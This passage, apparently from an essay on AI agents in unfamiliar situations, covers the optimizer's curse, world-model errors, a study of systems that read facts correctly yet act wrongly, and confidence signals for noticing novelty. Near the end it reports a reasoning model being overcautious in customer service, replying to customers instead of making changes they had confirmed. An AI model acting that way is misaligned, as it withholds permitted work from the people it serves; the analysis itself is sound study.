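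Choosing the option with the highest predicted value is dangerous when some options are unfamiliar. Suppose an agent has eleven equally good options. Its prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the ten familiar options and 5 for the unfamiliar one. The agent will choose the unfamiliar option 38% of the time, compared with 9% if it chose at random. With ten familiar and ten unfamiliar options, it will choose an unfamiliar one about 99% of the time, and the result will be, on average, nearly 8 points worse than predicted. This is the optimizer's curse again, made worse because the largest errors are among the unfamiliar options.

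Errors can also build up over a long imagined sequence, or pass from one part of the agent to another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. The robot loses track of the obstacle's position, so its world model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A short delay in carrying out the movement then leaves too little time to stop.

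A world model can also be accurate about everything that affects the task and still omit information that matters for safety. On the old server, all the files in the cache were temporary, so the agent's world model could predict exactly how much space a deletion would free without tracking which program had written them. On the new server, whether a deletion is harmless or disastrous depends on which program wrote the files.

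Removing the planner doesn't necessarily remove these errors. Some developers train a proposer on sequences that a world model generated. The finished proposer no longer uses the world model, but it may still have learned that model's mistakes.

One remedy is to lower an action's score when the world model's prediction for it is uncertain. If the agent in the eleven-option example subtracts twice the standard deviation of the error from each prediction, it chooses the unfamiliar option only about 3% of the time. However, it will also pass up unfamiliar options that really are better, and finding those was the main reason to search widely.

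The agent also needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. Designers often get one by training several world models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. That should work for the new storage command, since little in the models' training would make their predictions agree. It wouldn't work for the cache folder, because every model trained on the old server would confidently predict that clearing it is harmless. Wang and colleagues warn about a similar problem in systems whose world model and evaluator share the same data, because both can fail together.

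### Reading the facts and still choosing wrongly

An agent may have all the information it needs about a new situation and still do what it usually does. The large study *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested seventeen fast systems, most of them built to choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. It also tested a reasoning model, GPT-6.1, for comparison.

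These fast systems compare many options without simulating where any option leads. Every system also received the same complete list of options. The study therefore tests fast, learned choice and doesn't show whether considering more options is better or worse than considering one.

The researchers collected 19,663 situations from agent tasks, including household, grid-world and cooking games, customer service and coding. For each situation, they asked the system what to do next and asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. The system answered each question separately, so its factual answers couldn't help it decide what to do.

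In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This sounds as if reading hardly matters, but these systems read correctly most of the time, so most of their errors would fall there anyway. The error rates give a better picture:

| System | Right action overall | Wrong action when every fact was right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong |
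|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (commercial fast model) | 76% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-31B (most accurate fast system) | 81% | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-6.1 (reasoning) | 88% | 10% | 30% |

Systems chose wrong actions about two to three times as often when they had misread a fact. In the cooking game, their errors after a misreading were also more serious. Among the fourteen fast systems that chose correctly more than half the time, 20% of errors after a misread fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of errors after a correct reading. The fast systems in the table still chose wrongly about one time in five or six when they had every tested fact right.

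Two tests changed something the system would normally rely on, with very different results. In one, the cooking game stated that its rules differed from the usual ones, and four strong fast systems followed the new rules in 90% to 99% of situations. In the other, the researchers changed a single field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. For example, the record might now show a kind of ticket that the airline doesn't refund. Five of the stronger fast systems answered every question about the changed records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22% to 72% of cases, depending on the system.

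This is a small test, with 83 sets of matched cases, but it is the most worrying result for a propose-and-check agent. The systems adapted when someone told them the situation was new, but when one detail had changed in an otherwise familiar case, they often noticed the change and acted as if it made no difference.

Part of the problem is combining facts scattered through a long record. The researchers created 1,200 situations with a short list of rules that fully determined the right action. JEV chose correctly in 79% of them when given the full record and in 100% when given a bare list of the facts. When the researchers added JEV's own earlier answers to the record, it chose correctly in 97%. When ordinary code applied the rules to those answers, the choice was correct in 99.6%.

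A guard could work this way, with a model answering narrow questions and code making the decision. But it needs rules written in advance, and novel situations often lack them. In household tasks without such rules, giving JEV all the relevant facts raised its accuracy by only 5 percentage points, from 72% to 77%. Telling it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to the sink, raised its accuracy by 16 points.

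Reasoning made decisions more accurate but slower and more expensive. GPT-6.1 was 7 percentage points more accurate than the best fast system and 12 points more accurate than JEV. It cost about 70 times as much per decision as JEV and took about 2.3 seconds, compared with JEV's 0.2. Some of its remaining answers were marked wrong only because the answer key was too strict. In the cooking game, when GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly, 96% of the choices marked wrong were as good as the official answer. In customer service it did worse than several fast systems, mostly because it was too cautious. When the right step was to make a change, it often wrote back to the customer instead, even though the customer had usually just confirmed the change. The test counts this as a mistake, but the same caution might prevent the loss of backups on an unfamiliar server.

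A second fast system would catch fewer of these errors than one might expect, because fast systems share many of them. All fourteen of the better fast systems chose wrongly in the same 141 situations, despite having every tested fact right. If their errors had been unrelated, this should not have happened in any situation. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141, so a slower model is a better check there, but it would still miss more than half of the errors.

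### Noticing that something is new

Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognize an unusual situation as a mark of real expertise. An agent with that ability could act on its first idea most of the time, and slow down or ask someone when the idea might not apply.

The simplest signal is the agent's own confidence, but Li and colleagues found that it is much more useful for some agents than for others. JEV's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. On the 1,200 situations with rules, the researchers had JEV answer the factual questions and choose again only when its confidence was below 70%. This happened in 38% of situations and raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%. Gemma, however, was 98% confident on average and right only 79% of the time, so the same threshold would rarely have triggered a second look.

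These are mostly ordinary situations, and confidence may be least reliable in the situations where it is needed most. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was close to 100% while it was building the ring of stones that would lose the game. An agent that clears the cache on the new server would probably be just as confident. Designers can also use signals from outside the agent, such as a record of which software has changed since training. On the new server, this record would be enough to make the agent ask before its first deletion.

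Once an agent knows that a situation is new, it may be able to learn how the situation works. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test measures this ability by putting an agent in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what its goal is. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored below 1%.

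By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Older results on how badly AI systems handle unfamiliar surroundings, including those for the small chess networks, are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can now do.

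The scores don't show which design is better in new surroundings, because a model that reasons at length may be examining one idea or comparing several. They also come from games, where a wrong move leads only to a few extra steps or a restart. An agent that learns by trying things could master the new storage system just as quickly, but it might lose the backups while finding out what the unfamiliar command does. It could experiment safely on a copy of the server if the copy includes whatever is new. If the copy's cache folder were empty, the agent would not discover that the real folder contains customers' uploads.
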